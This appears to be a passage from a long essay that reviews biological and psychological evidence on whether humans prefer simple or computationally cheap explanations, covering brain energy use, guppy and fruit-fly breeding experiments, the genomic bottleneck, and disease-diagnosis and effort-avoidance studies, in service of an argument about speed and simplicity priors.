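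Speed and energy efficiency can conflict. LMU's *Considering metabolism in cognitive models*, which describes work by Philipp Haueis and David Colaço, gives the example of axons, the fibres that carry impulses from one neuron to another. Thick axons are faster than thin ones but transmit less information per unit of energy. Hubinger suggested that energy efficiency is closely tied to speed, but this isn't true of axons. Selection for speed alone would tend to produce thicker axons than selection for energy efficiency alone.

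A penalty on energy also favours short messages, at least for the signals inside a brain. Attwell and Laughlin predicted from their figures that at most 15% of neurons should be active at the same time, and the visual system does seem to represent a scene with few active neurons. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also saves energy by concentrating on the inputs it failed to predict. If common events take few impulses and rare ones take many, the average message is short, as in Shannon's efficient code. This alone does not establish that saving energy led to a preference for short explanations, and Jamadar and colleagues caution that much of the work on how evolution balanced energy against function rests on models.

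### The energy a thought adds

Thinking hard adds little to the brain's energy use. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that a goal-directed task raises it by about 5%, or 0.85 watts for a brain that uses 17 watts. If the forager spends an hour working out what is wrong with the exhausted brother, the extra energy comes to about 0.7 kilocalories, compared with the roughly 350 the brain uses in a day. Walking slowly roughly doubles the body's resting energy use, so the forager would burn the same extra energy in about 36 seconds of walking.

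The 5% is a typical upper figure, and measurements vary. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, found that increases in whole-brain studies ranged from zero to 10%. Energy use in active regions can rise by as much as 50%, but activity falls in other regions at the same time. People who read while sitting use about as much energy as people who just sit. Professional chess players measured during a laboratory match did not use significantly more energy than at rest, despite a popular belief that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day at tournaments.

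Not everyone accepts that thinking takes little energy. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* points to animal studies in which cognitive tasks depleted glucose in particular brain regions while blood glucose stayed the same. These findings are compatible with the 5% figure, since one region can run low while the brain as a whole uses hardly any more energy. Learning may also be an exception. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that energy use tends to be highest when people are learning a completely new skill and can return to the resting level once they have practised it. Searching for an explanation may therefore well take more energy than using one, though practising a skill isn't the same as looking for an explanation.

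Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka conclude that selection has probably acted much more strongly on the structure of the brain than on how eagerly animals use it. This undermines part of the contrast between a network with a fixed number of steps and a brain that saves food by being efficient. The contrast holds over many generations, because selection can produce a smaller or more energy-efficient brain. Within one lifetime, however, the forager's brain is rather like the network, because it is already running and leaving it idle saves almost no energy.

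The 0.7 kilocalories leave out some of the energy that supports an hour's thought. Some of the brain's resting activity seems to keep it ready. Jamadar and colleagues describe analyses in which a much quieter brain would use less energy but would be slow to start a task, so part of the energy used at rest goes towards the speed of later thoughts. Laborious thinking may also need more neurons to finish in the same time, and those neurons use energy day and night. A lineage that came to rely on laborious explanations could therefore need a larger brain and more energy to run it, even though no single explanation made much difference. Selection can act on very small differences if a population is large and there is enough time.

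Thinking also takes time and attention. An animal absorbed in a problem may miss a meal or a predator, which could easily matter more than the energy it uses. People experience hard thinking as effortful, but Otto and colleagues (2026) write that cognitive neuroscience has no agreed explanation of why.

### Guppies and fruit flies

The amount of energy a brain uses doesn't show how selection responded to that demand. For a long time, the main evidence came from comparisons between species. The well-known expensive-tissue hypothesis held that animals with large brains compensate with small guts, since guts also need a lot of energy. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* recounts how Navarrete and colleagues tested this in 100 mammal species. Species with larger brains tended to have smaller fat stores, but not smaller guts or other energy-intensive organs.

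Such patterns are weak evidence about selection in any case. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that a correlation between brain size and, say, diet may be spurious, or the causation may run the other way. They instead model mathematically how a female body divides its energy between tissues as it grows, with genes controlling how much energy for growth each tissue gets at each age. With suitable settings, the model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of modern humans fairly well, and those of earlier and smaller-brained species less well. In the model, large brains evolve as a by-product of selection for ovarian follicles, the structures in which eggs mature. This result comes from only one model so far, so it describes what could have happened. Still, it shows how a lineage could acquire an organ that uses a lot of energy without much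 selection for what the organ does.

Breeding experiments get around the problem, because the experimenter decides what to select for and then sees what else changes. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies, small tropical fish, for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations the brains of the two groups differed by about 9%. Females from the large-brained lines did better at learning to tell apart two different numbers of symbols. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, especially the males, and nearly a fifth fewer young in their first brood. This single species of fish therefore showed the trade-off between brain and gut size that Navarrete and colleagues did not find across mammals.

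Mery and Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning ability. In each generation, the flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. They later chose again between the two jellies without quinine, and the next generation came from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. The bitter fruit changed from one generation to the next, so an inborn preference for one fruit did not help. Within about 15 generations, the flies learned noticeably better than flies from unselected lines. In a 2003 follow-up, however, larvae from the selected lines did worse than larvae from unselected lines when they had to compete for scarce food.

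The larvae had no quinine to learn about in that contest, so the capacity for learning, rather than its use, apparently held them back. That agrees with the human figures. But each act of learning may also harm an insect. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite evidence that forming a long-term memory, which requires making new proteins, can reduce an insect's chance of producing healthy offspring or of surviving when food is short. They know of no direct comparison with mammals, but suspect that cognition takes proportionally more energy in insects.

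The two experiments establish the energy half of step 1, that brains and learning reduce fitness in other ways. Neither measured how the animals would rank two explanations, or even whether the better learners learned simpler rules.

### Ten bits per second

There is much less evidence about time. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. Champions at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so they take in about 65 bits, or roughly 12 per second. Estimates for other activities range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

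The senses take in information far faster than people act on it. The six million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, something like 100 million for every bit that a person acts on. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate of how fast people act on information leaves out the unconscious signals they use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter when somebody weighs two explanations.

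Zheng and Meister find that none of the usual explanations accounts for the gap. Noisy neurons can't explain it, because a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. Nor does the brain appear to keep many spare copies of its circuits, since a small stroke can abolish vision in part of the visual field. Much of the gap arises because the senses work in parallel while thought handles one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine thousands at once would have a huge advantage. This limit may go back to the earliest nervous systems, which steered animals towards food, because an animal is in one place at a time and has to choose one movement. That might explain how the limit arose, but not what in the brain's wiring maintains it.

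Zheng and Meister argue that people can survive at 10 bits per second because their ancestors settled in a niche where the world changes slowly enough. Even that rate is necessary only in the worst situations, and a much lower one would be enough most of the time.

If so, selection on time worked more like a deadline than like a penalty on every extra second of thought. An explanation that takes a minute is as good as one that takes a second if the leopard is more than a minute away. Most speed priors, by contrast, penalise an explanation for each extra second. A forager who has until morning to think about a sick brother, or a physicist who has a whole career to think about a problem, is far from any deadline of the kind selection enforced, and would have little inherited reason to care how long the reasoning takes. This is only an inference from the niche argument, however. Selection may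 have favoured faster thought all along and been stopped by the limit that nobody can explain.

The slow rate also suggests that longer explanations take longer to learn from other people, however quick they are to use afterwards. At 10 bits per second, a 300-bit explanation takes half a minute to hear and understand, and a 600-bit one takes a minute. For people who learn most of what they know from each other, a preference for short explanations could therefore save time without anybody counting computing steps. The number of bits depends on what the listener already expects, as with the fairy language, so a familiar kind of story would take less time than its length in words suggests.

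### A genome too small to list the brain

Selection for short descriptions acted on the genome, an organism's complete DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Each base is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. As Zheng and Meister point out, this is a very generous upper limit on what genes can contribute to the brain, because it assumes that every base has its own effect on the wiring. Recording the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at 5 bits each would take about 80,000 times as much space.

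Recording which neurons the connections join would take even more information. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion connections would take about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and made it central to *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Researchers have since trained artificial networks under a similar limit.

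The genome therefore has to contain rules for growing a brain. The retina, for example, has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and each type repeats across the whole field of vision with the same sorts of connections. A change to a single gene can alter the circuit in thousands of places.

Copying errors probably limit the useful part of the genome more than space does. Genes take up only a small fraction of the human genome, and some lungfish have genomes more than ten times as long. Every child carries dozens of new mutations, most of them harmless because most bases matter little, but each additional base that has to be correct is another one that a mutation can spoil. This risk acts as a penalty that increases gradually with the length of the useful part, so it resembles a simplicity prior more than a storage limit does.

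Mutation also favours simple forms, even before selection acts. Suppose one form needs 10 particular bases to be right and another needs 20. A random sequence meets the first requirement about once in a million tries (4^10) and the second about once in a trillion (4^20), so random changes produce the simpler form about a million times as often. Solomonoff's coin-tossing argument works the same way, with two possible outcomes at each step instead of four. Johnston and colleagues (2022) found this bias in the shapes of RNA molecules and in clusters of proteins, where simple and symmetrical forms turn up far more often than they would if all possible forms were equally likely. Selection can act only on forms that mutation has already produced, so a simple form may spread just because it appeared first, even if a complicated one would have worked slightly better.

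It would take much more evidence to extend the RNA result to ways of thinking. Hubinger's point about simple search algorithms also implies that a short genome need not build a brain that prefers short explanations. It can build one that learns a great deal. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who memorised at a champion's pace for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire just under 4 gigabytes, about five times the upper limit for the genome.

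### A prior over brains

If we treat the recipe for a brain as a program, natural selection looks more like Levin's mixture of length and time than like a pure speed prior or a pure simplicity prior. Mutation works against long recipes, and the need for food works against brains that use a lot of energy. Selection also favors brains that get things right, but a formal treatment would account for this through the data, not the prior. Nobody knows the biological counterpart of Levin's exchange rate, which would be something like how many useful bases are worth one watt.

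"Speed prior" only loosely describes the energy penalty, most of which comes from keeping neurons alive and sending signals over long distances. The number of steps in a line of reasoning matters little unless there is a deadline.

That is a problem for step 3, the claim that such a penalty need not reach the inner search. The human case would strongly support this claim if selection had heavily penalised laborious explanations and people had come to favour them anyway. But if an hour of hard thought takes as much extra energy as half a minute's walk, people may disregard how much computation an explanation takes simply because doing so did their ancestors little harm. A better test of whether a strong penalty reaches the inner search would be to look at cases where the penalty on thinking was severe, such as the snap judgements of an animal being chased by a predator, or what a starving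 fly commits to long-term memory.

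## Experiments on whether people prefer simple explanations

Natural selection could have produced minds that prefer short explanations, quick ones or neither. Figures on brain energy don't show which, and psychologists have tried to find out by experiment. Chater and Vitányi made the most ambitious claim in 2003, when they proposed that simplicity might be an organising principle for all of cognitive science, from perception to learning and reasoning.

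Most of the evidence for their programme comes from tasks that don't mention explanations. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) lists several such findings, including that people learn simpler concepts more easily and find simpler items easier to separate from noise. Someone sorting coloured shapes into two groups, for example, will quickly learn the rule "the black ones" but take longer to learn "the black triangles and the white squares". Lombrozo also cites the phrases that people hear in language and music.

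As she points out, though, participants in these tasks never judge an explanation. They draw inferences from hypotheses they may not know they hold. A longer rule also takes more steps to apply, so slow learning could be due to the rule's length or the work of applying it. To test whether people rank explanations by simplicity, the first half of step 2, experimenters have to let them choose between two explanations.

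### One disease or two

Lombrozo asked participants to diagnose an alien with two symptoms, sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes the sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes the spots. Almost all participants diagnosed Tritchet's when they knew nothing about how common the diseases were. This is weak evidence that people favor simplicity for its own sake, because if all three diseases are about equally rare, Tritchet's alone is more likely than the other two together.

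In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's always affected 50. In one version, the other two diseases affected 268 and 280. If those two occur independently, about 100 aliens have both, twice as many as have Tritchet's, but 67% of the students who read this version chose Tritchet's. In the version that most favored the two-disease explanation, it was ten times as likely as Tritchet's, and 39% chose Tritchet's. Only 18 students read each version, so these percentages are rough.

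Lombrozo fitted a curve to the students' choices across all eight versions. As a group, they responded to the frequencies about as strongly as they should have, but they favored the single disease as if it had started out four times as likely as the pair (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). The two-disease explanation had to be about four times as likely before the choices split evenly. A simplicity prior would give the same advantage to an explanation that was 2 bits shorter. The factor of four describes the group, and it could be about the same if some students always chose one disease while the rest did the arithmetic.

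In a third experiment, the students weren't told how common the diseases were, but watched slides of aliens testing positive or negative for each one. They then explained Treda's symptoms and estimated how common each disease was. When two diseases were twice as likely as one, students who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who chose two diseases estimated it at 8%, close to the true figure of about 7%. Choosing the simple explanation apparently changed what people remembered of the evidence.

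Far fewer students preferred the simpler explanation when Lombrozo did the arithmetic for them. In a version where 50 aliens had the single disease, she added that about 73 had both of the others. Only 17% of the students who read that line chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who read the same version without it. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a much weaker effect, and 46% still chose the single disease.

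### Which causes people count

Suppose someone is exhausted and losing weight. One explanation is that depression caused insomnia and a poor appetite, which led to the exhaustion and weight loss. This names three causes but leaves only the depression unexplained. Another explanation is that the insomnia and poor appetite arose separately, which names only two causes but leaves both unexplained. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes or with fewer unexplained causes.

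They returned to Zorg, where Hummel's disease could now cause both Tritchet's and Morad's, which together produced the two symptoms. The explanation that started with Hummel's named more diseases, but 83% of participants preferred it. In a comparison version, Hummel's could cause only Tritchet's, which produced both symptoms by itself. Both explanations then had one unexplained cause, and 44% chose the one with Hummel's. Only 36 people took part in this experiment, but a second one, with 291, gave similar results. Its participants first saw which diseases each of 120 aliens had. When one explanation had fewer unexplained causes, people behaved as if its prior probability were 0.69, or odds of a little over 2 to 1. When the number was the same, they showed no bias.

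Counting only unexplained causes is closer to description length than counting all causes. If a listener already knows that Hummel's usually brings on the other two diseases, naming Hummel's is nearly enough, while two diseases that occur together by coincidence have to be stated separately. Participants as a group favored explanations with fewer unexplained causes, but those who appealed to simplicity mostly did so to defend explanations with fewer diseases in total. In the second experiment, 22 of the 25 people who defended their choice this way had chosen the explanation with fewer diseases.

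People also tend to forget about causes that an explanation rules out. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked about old museum clocks that run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, while worn gears cause one and a winding malfunction causes the other. If each fault is present in 80% of the clocks, the probability of misplaced spring-plugs without the other two faults is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%. The probability of the other two faults without misplaced spring-plugs is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%, four times as high. But anyone who ignores the absent faults compares 80% with 64% and prefers the single fault. Across three studies, the 982 participants leaned towards the single fault more than the probabilities justified, and did so less when the experimenters made the absent faults harder to ignore.

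This makes Lombrozo's factor of four harder to interpret. Her calculation assumes that "Tritchet's syndrome" leaves open whether the alien has other diseases. If a student took it to mean Tritchet's and nothing else, the odds in favour of two diseases in her most lopsided version were about 290 to 1 rather than 10 to 1, because nearly every alien had at least one of the common diseases. Her estimate of the bias would then be too low, but much of that bias would come from what people left out of the calculation rather than from a preference for simplicity itself.

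### Preschool children and a light-up toy

In *Ockham's razor as inductive bias in preschooler's causal explanations*, Bonawitz and colleagues turned the disease task into a game for children aged about four to six at a museum in the Boston area. A red chip made one part of a toy light up and spin, a green chip did the same for another part, and a blue chip set off both. The experimenter was secretly working the switches. The child helped to count one blue chip and several red and green ones into a container, and the experimenter poured them all into a bag. She then pretended to knock the bag over by accident so that something fell into the toy out of sight, and both parts lit up. The child had to say what had fallen in.

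With three red and three green chips, which the researchers treated as even odds, significantly more children answered blue than answered red and green. As the number of red and green chips increased, more children answered red and green. But even with 18 of each, when that pair was supposedly six times as likely, over 30% answered blue.

These odds depend on the assumption that one chip was as likely to fall out as two. The researchers acknowledge that children may have thought otherwise, but argue that their answers would then not have shifted steadily with the number of chips. That argument isn't convincing, because even a child who thought one chip was more likely to fall out than two would have had more reason to say "red and green" as the number of those chips rose. With three of each, blue was the better guess for any child who thought that two chips would fall out less than a quarter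 of the time.

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo report that in the fuller version that Bonawitz and Lombrozo published in 2012, children preferred the single chip unless the pair was much more likely, while adults preferred the pair. The preference may also change during childhood. The Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* describes work by Walker, Bonawitz and Lombrozo in which asking children to explain strengthened the preference for simplicity in five-year-olds, but not in four- or six-year-olds.

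### Ten dots and two flower beds

Piasini and colleagues, in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, used a visual task instead of diseases and stated probabilities. Participants saw ten red dots on a screen, with one black shape above them and another below. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds. On each trial, the computer picked one of the shapes at random, picked a point on it and scattered the dots around that point. The participant then had to say which bed the flower was in. The researchers tested 202 people in four groups, each with its own pair of shapes. Each person made 500 choices and received feedback only after every hundred.

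In one version, one shape was a single point and the other a short line. The flower could be anywhere along the line, so the line can account for more patterns of dots, but this flexibility counts against it, as it did against the vague diagnosis of the exhausted brother. If the dots centre exactly halfway between the point and the middle of the line, someone who chooses the nearest shape has no reason to prefer either. With the dimensions in the researchers' worked example, an ideal statistician would still favour the point by about 1.4 to 1, because most positions along the line fit the dots less well than its middle does.

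The other versions tested other forms of flexibility. For each, Piasini and colleagues calculated a sensitivity, which is 0 for someone who considers only distance and 1 for someone who corrects for complexity as much as the ideal statistician.

| Kind of complexity | Shapes | Sensitivity when asked which bed the seeds came from | Sensitivity when asked which shape was closest |
|---|---|---|---|
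| Dimensionality | A point and a line | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | Two equal lines, one with its end towards the middle of the screen | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | A short line and a longer one | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness | Two equal curves, one bending around the middle of the screen and one bending away | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People favoured the simpler shape in all four versions, but often not by the right amount. They corrected far too much for the difference between a point and a line and hardly at all for the length of a line. This made their answers worse. People whose sensitivity was further from 1 tended to get fewer answers right, especially in the point-and-line version. But even the ideal statistician, who corrects perfectly, would have got only about five more trials right out of 500 than someone who always chose the nearest shape. The researchers deliberately kept this gain small so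 that people would have little chance to learn the preference during the experiment.

The last column of the table shows results from a second group of 201 people, who had to say which shape was closest to the centre of the cloud of dots. People still tended to choose the simpler shape, although complexity is irrelevant to that question and the tendency was now a mistake. The new instructions roughly halved the sensitivity in the point-and-line version and changed it little in the others. Careless answers or blurred vision are unlikely explanations, because in the researchers' simulations random choices did not produce a preference for the simpler shape, and strong visual noise pushed choices towards the more complex one.

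Piasini and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks on the same tasks, with 50 networks for each question. The networks that learned to name the source of the dots favoured the simpler shape by close to the ideal amount. Those that learned to name the closest shape showed almost no preference for simplicity. The researchers conclude that people inherently favour simplicity when they interpret uncertain information, while the networks did so only if their training rewarded it.

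I doubt that the comparison supports such a sharp contrast. Each network learned its task with the right answers supplied, whereas the people had lifelong habits and received only brief instructions and a little practice. A better counterpart to the second human group would be a network that learned to name the source and then had to judge distances without retraining, and it would probably have kept its preference too. The more useful result for the four-step argument is that how the networks ranked shapes depended on which answers their training rewarded. A human preference could have a similar origin if guessing causes correctly has been more beneficial, over a lifetime or over evolution, than judging which of two shapes is nearer.

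The journal eLife published the study as a preprint with its reviews. One reviewer questioned whether sensitivity to these quantities means that people prefer simpler shapes, and whether the results would hold beyond four pairs of shapes. The researchers answered that when both shapes fit the dots equally well, people choose the simpler one more often, and that the raw choices show this. This is a reasonable but minimal definition of a preference. The researchers did not ask participants which shape better accounted for the dots, and participants may not have noticed that they were favouring either one. On the number of shapes, the researchers noted that two of the four kinds of complexity vary from trial to trial even when the shapes are fixed, but agreed that a wider range would be worth testing.

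Another reviewer doubted that people could calculate such corrections on the spot. Piasini and colleagues had speculated that people give most weight to whatever is easiest to compute. It is easy to see, for example, that a point has fewer dimensions than a line. Volume, to which people were least sensitive, is hard to compute in general. But the researchers noted in their reply that in this task it depends only on the length of the line. It is also easy to see which of two lines is longer, so difficulty of computation doesn't obviously explain why people almost ignored volume.

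### When people prefer more causes

The preference for fewer causes can reverse when people rate an answer instead of choosing a diagnosis. Zemla and colleagues (2017) collected answers to questions about history, public health, law and social policy from an internet forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo list this study as an exception to the usual pattern. Readers gave higher ratings to explanations they found more complex and to those with more unexplained causes, whereas Pacer and Lombrozo found that people try to minimise the number of unexplained causes.

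Long explanations from a forum may also be better written, so Zemla and colleagues wrote their own for a second experiment. For each of six questions, such as why China's population was still growing despite the one-child policy, they wrote two explanations with different causes and joined them to make a third. Of 90 participants, 75 rated the joined explanations higher on average than the separate ones.

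The participants were probably taking the causes as given and judging whether they were enough to produce the result. If they had been judging which explanation was more likely to be true, preferring the one with two causes would have been an error, since two claims can't be more probable together than one of them alone. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both of Treda's symptoms, so a second disease explains nothing further. But exemptions for ethnic minorities don't guarantee that China's population will grow, so a second cause makes the growth less surprising.

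Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, try to reconcile the two sets of results by proposing that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the thing it explains. In their studies, people predicted, produced and preferred simple explanations for simple events and complex ones for complex events. If they are right, the forager may choose one illness because the brother's trouble looks like a simple event, but might want several causes for the break-up of the band.

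Johnson and colleagues trace both preferences to two rules of thumb. People take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. In their first study, people thought that a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one particular disease than to have two others together. The average answer was 2.19 points towards the single disease on a scale that ran to 5 in each direction. When asked which of two sick elves was more likely to develop both symptoms, people leaned 1.41 points towards the one with two diseases. The text said only that each disease "can" cause its symptoms and gave no figures.

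The influence of these rules of thumb should depend on how reliable the causes are. If every disease always produces its symptoms, both explanations fit perfectly and only the preference for simplicity should affect the choice. If the diseases produce their symptoms only some of the time, complexity should begin to count in an explanation's favour. In the second study, the average answer favoured the single disease by 3.81 points when the causes never failed, and by about 2.5 points when they failed a fifth of the time or more. Lombrozo's experiments with aliens, whose diseases always produce their symptoms, may therefore have measured the preference near its strongest. Johnson and colleagues also report a stronger preference for simplicity in physical systems than in social ones.

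The rule about fit is less well supported than the rule about prior probability. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) used very similar scenarios and found the opposite, that people judged the symptoms more likely under the simpler explanation. The *Supplementary materials for “Simplicity as a Cue to Probability”* describe a further study of whether small differences in wording explained the conflicting results. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo tested 544 adults on three arrangements of causes and effects and found that how strongly people preferred the simple explanation depended on the arrangement.

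### Whether the number of causes matters at all

*Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* challenges the usual reading of the disease experiments more directly. If people think simple explanations are more likely before they see any symptoms, they should overestimate how common the single cause is relative to the pair. In these studies, they made mathematical mistakes that favoured the pair instead. People were sometimes biased towards the single cause when they judged the explanations in light of the symptoms. But this bias disappeared when the researchers made the description of the pair easier to take in, or when people had already worked through several similar cases, even though the number of causes stayed the same.

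The paper therefore proposes that people may prefer explanations that are easy to process. That would explain why Lombrozo's students stopped choosing the single disease once she told them how many aliens had both of the other diseases. It also fits a 1994 experiment by Lagnado that Lombrozo describes. Twenty graduate students in computer science saw the same medical problem with several different sets of probabilities, including the probability of having both diseases, and most chose whichever explanation was more probable.

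If people choose explanations by ease of processing, step 2 fails for the reason Endress gave. The disease tasks can't separate simplicity from ease of processing, because their single-cause explanation also takes less arithmetic to evaluate.

The shape experiment is harder to explain in this way. Its participants made 500 choices each, far more than the handful of cases in a typical disease study, and still favoured the simpler shape overall. Practice also doesn't make a line and a point equally flexible, so it gives people no reason to stop allowing for flexibility. The two kinds of experiment may measure different things. In the disease studies, people consciously work through a verbal puzzle with awkward sums, whereas in the shape experiment they make quick visual judgements that most would find hard to justify.

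### From online volunteers to an evolved trait

Most of the participants in these experiments were students at what Lombrozo calls an elite university or people paid to answer questionnaires online, many of them in the United States. Pacer and Lombrozo also excluded about half of the people they recruited for failing questions on what they had just read, and Piasini and colleagues kept only participants who got at least 60% or 70% of their choices right, depending on the shapes. Such samples can show that attentive modern adults prefer simple explanations, how much contrary evidence it takes to outweigh this preference, and whether it persists despite instructions to do something else, but they provide very little evidence about where it came from.

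Natural selection is only one possible source of this preference. School could be another, since students meet hundreds of puzzles like 2, 4, 6, 8 that are designed to have one neat answer. People also learn that simplicity is supposed to be a virtue. *The Allure of Simplicity* reports experiments with 1,312 people in which just labelling an explanation "simplest" sometimes drew people to it even when the probabilities favored another. Labels such as "most complex" or "most unifying" did not reliably do this. The effect of "simplest" is more likely to come from culture than from genes, because people were reacting to a word of praise.

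The museum children had less schooling, which makes their results valuable despite the problem with the chips. But a four-year-old has already heard several years of explanations from adults. Evidence from infants, other species, or people who grew up without schools or written puzzles would bear more directly on an evolved preference. None of the experiments described here includes any, so applying their results to a forager choosing between one illness and two means extrapolating from students diagnosing aliens.

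The four-step argument does not fail if people learn the preference, because natural selection still produced the mind that learns it. But selection would then have built a general learner, and its standard for ranking explanations would have come from experience. People would be more like the networks that favoured simple shapes because their training rewarded it, and the preference would be weaker evidence about how a penalty on slow or energy-hungry brains affects the searches those brains carry out.

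## Experiments on whether the preference serves accuracy or saves effort

The forager who blames one illness for the brother's exhaustion and weight loss may do so because one illness is more often the right answer, or because it takes less thought than two. The four-step argument depends on which it is. If people like simple explanations because they are easy to process, then natural selection's penalty on brains that were slow and used a lot of energy also affected which explanations those brains prefer. Humans would then be an example of a penalty on time and energy use passing from an outer process to its product, which is the opposite of what step 3 needs.

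Step 2 is mostly about the effort of using an explanation, but most of the experiments end once people have judged one. They are therefore better evidence about the effort of searching for an explanation, which includes comparing the candidates.

### Avoiding mental effort

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", which says that an animal gradually learns to choose whichever of two equally rewarding actions takes less effort. Many researchers assumed that the law also applied to thinking, but Kool, McGuire and colleagues found no direct test of this, so they ran their own in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010).

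In the first experiment, 43 people each chose 500 times between two decks of cards. If the number on the card was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In the easy deck, the colour matched the previous card 90% of the time, so people could mostly stay with one task. In the hard deck, it matched only 10% of the time, so they had to keep switching. They chose the easy deck on 68% of turns.

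The experimenters had told participants that the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they weren't choosing the easy deck to finish early. Fourteen people made more mistakes with the easy deck but still chose it 80% of the time, which suggests they weren't just avoiding mistakes. Twelve people who denied noticing any difference between the decks chose the easy one 71% of the time. In a later experiment, 16 people checked two-digit subtractions. They took an average of 2.0 seconds on problems that required carrying a digit and 1.2 seconds on the others, and they chose problems without carrying 73% of the time.

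*The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports that a sample of 811 people avoided the more demanding option in 65% of choices. This is a moderate preference, since random choices would produce 50%. People with higher IQs avoided the demanding option slightly more, so people don't seem to avoid it just because they find it too hard. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* reports that many people don't care which option they get when the two are nearly equally demanding.

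People also avoid hard decisions about money. In *Demand avoidance in value‑based choice under risk*, da Silva Castanheira and Otto (2026) let people choose between easy and hard decisions about gambles. In the easy decisions, one gamble was clearly worth more than the other, for example $301 against $243 on average. In the hard ones, the two gambles were worth almost exactly the same. People preferred the easy decisions, but their pupils widened more during them than during the hard ones. This surprised the researchers, because wider pupils normally indicate more effort. People may therefore have been avoiding something other than effort, such as the discomfort of not knowing which gamble was better.

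*The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) found that tasks requiring more mental effort also felt more unpleasant. It combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people from 29 countries rated 358 tasks on the same questionnaire. The relationship held among people with and without a university education. Of the 15 characteristics of people and tasks tested, only one made a significant difference: effort felt somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia.

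Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, accept that the relationship is strong but not that thinking itself is unpleasant. In their view, the questionnaire's effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely somebody thinks, and its measure of unpleasantness is an item about frustration. The relationship may therefore show only that difficult tasks are frustrating. They also point out that the studies may not have included thinking that people choose to do. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* supports this objection. It found that effort demanded by a task went with negative feelings, while effort that people chose to give went with positive ones. Chosen effort would include a forager puzzling over a brother's illness or a physicist working on a theory for twenty years.

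The evidence is still good enough to show that people often treat mental effort as a drawback. An hour of hard thought uses hardly any extra energy, so they can't simply be responding to the calories burned. The human mind did acquire some kind of penalty on thinking, whether through selection or learning.

But the card players were choosing what to do rather than what to believe. Someone who prefers subtractions without carrying doesn't think the answers to those problems are more likely to be correct. The preference for simplicity is a judgment about which explanation is better, and a dislike of effort could affect which problems people take on without affecting how they judge the answers.

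### Trading effort against accuracy

The motives of being accurate and saving effort can be compatible. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) developed resource-rational analysis, which treats human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. The researcher works out which way of thinking gives the highest expected benefit after accounting for the computation it requires, and then checks whether people think that way.

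Suppose a forager can accept the first single illness that fits, which is right 70% of the time and takes 1 unit of effort, or also check combinations of illnesses, which is right 80% of the time and takes 5 units. If the right answer is worth 100 units, the quick method yields 70 − 1 = 69 on average and the careful one 80 − 5 = 75. If the right answer is worth only 20, the quick method yields 14 − 1 = 13 and the careful one 16 − 5 = 11. The forager should therefore check combinations only when the illness is serious.

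A mind that works like this penalises computation in its own search, so the penalty isn't confined to the outer process. But the mind doesn't necessarily penalise explanations that are slow to use. The forager in the example subtracts the effort of reaching a diagnosis, but not the effort of reasoning with it afterwards. A full analysis would also subtract that later effort, weighted by how often the forager expects to use the diagnosis.

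The approach is hard to refute because it is flexible. If people turn out to be more careful than the calculation predicts, the researcher can give effort less weight. The approach is more useful when it predicts a change. If people prefer simple explanations to save effort, that preference should weaken when accuracy matters more.

### When people are asked to be accurate

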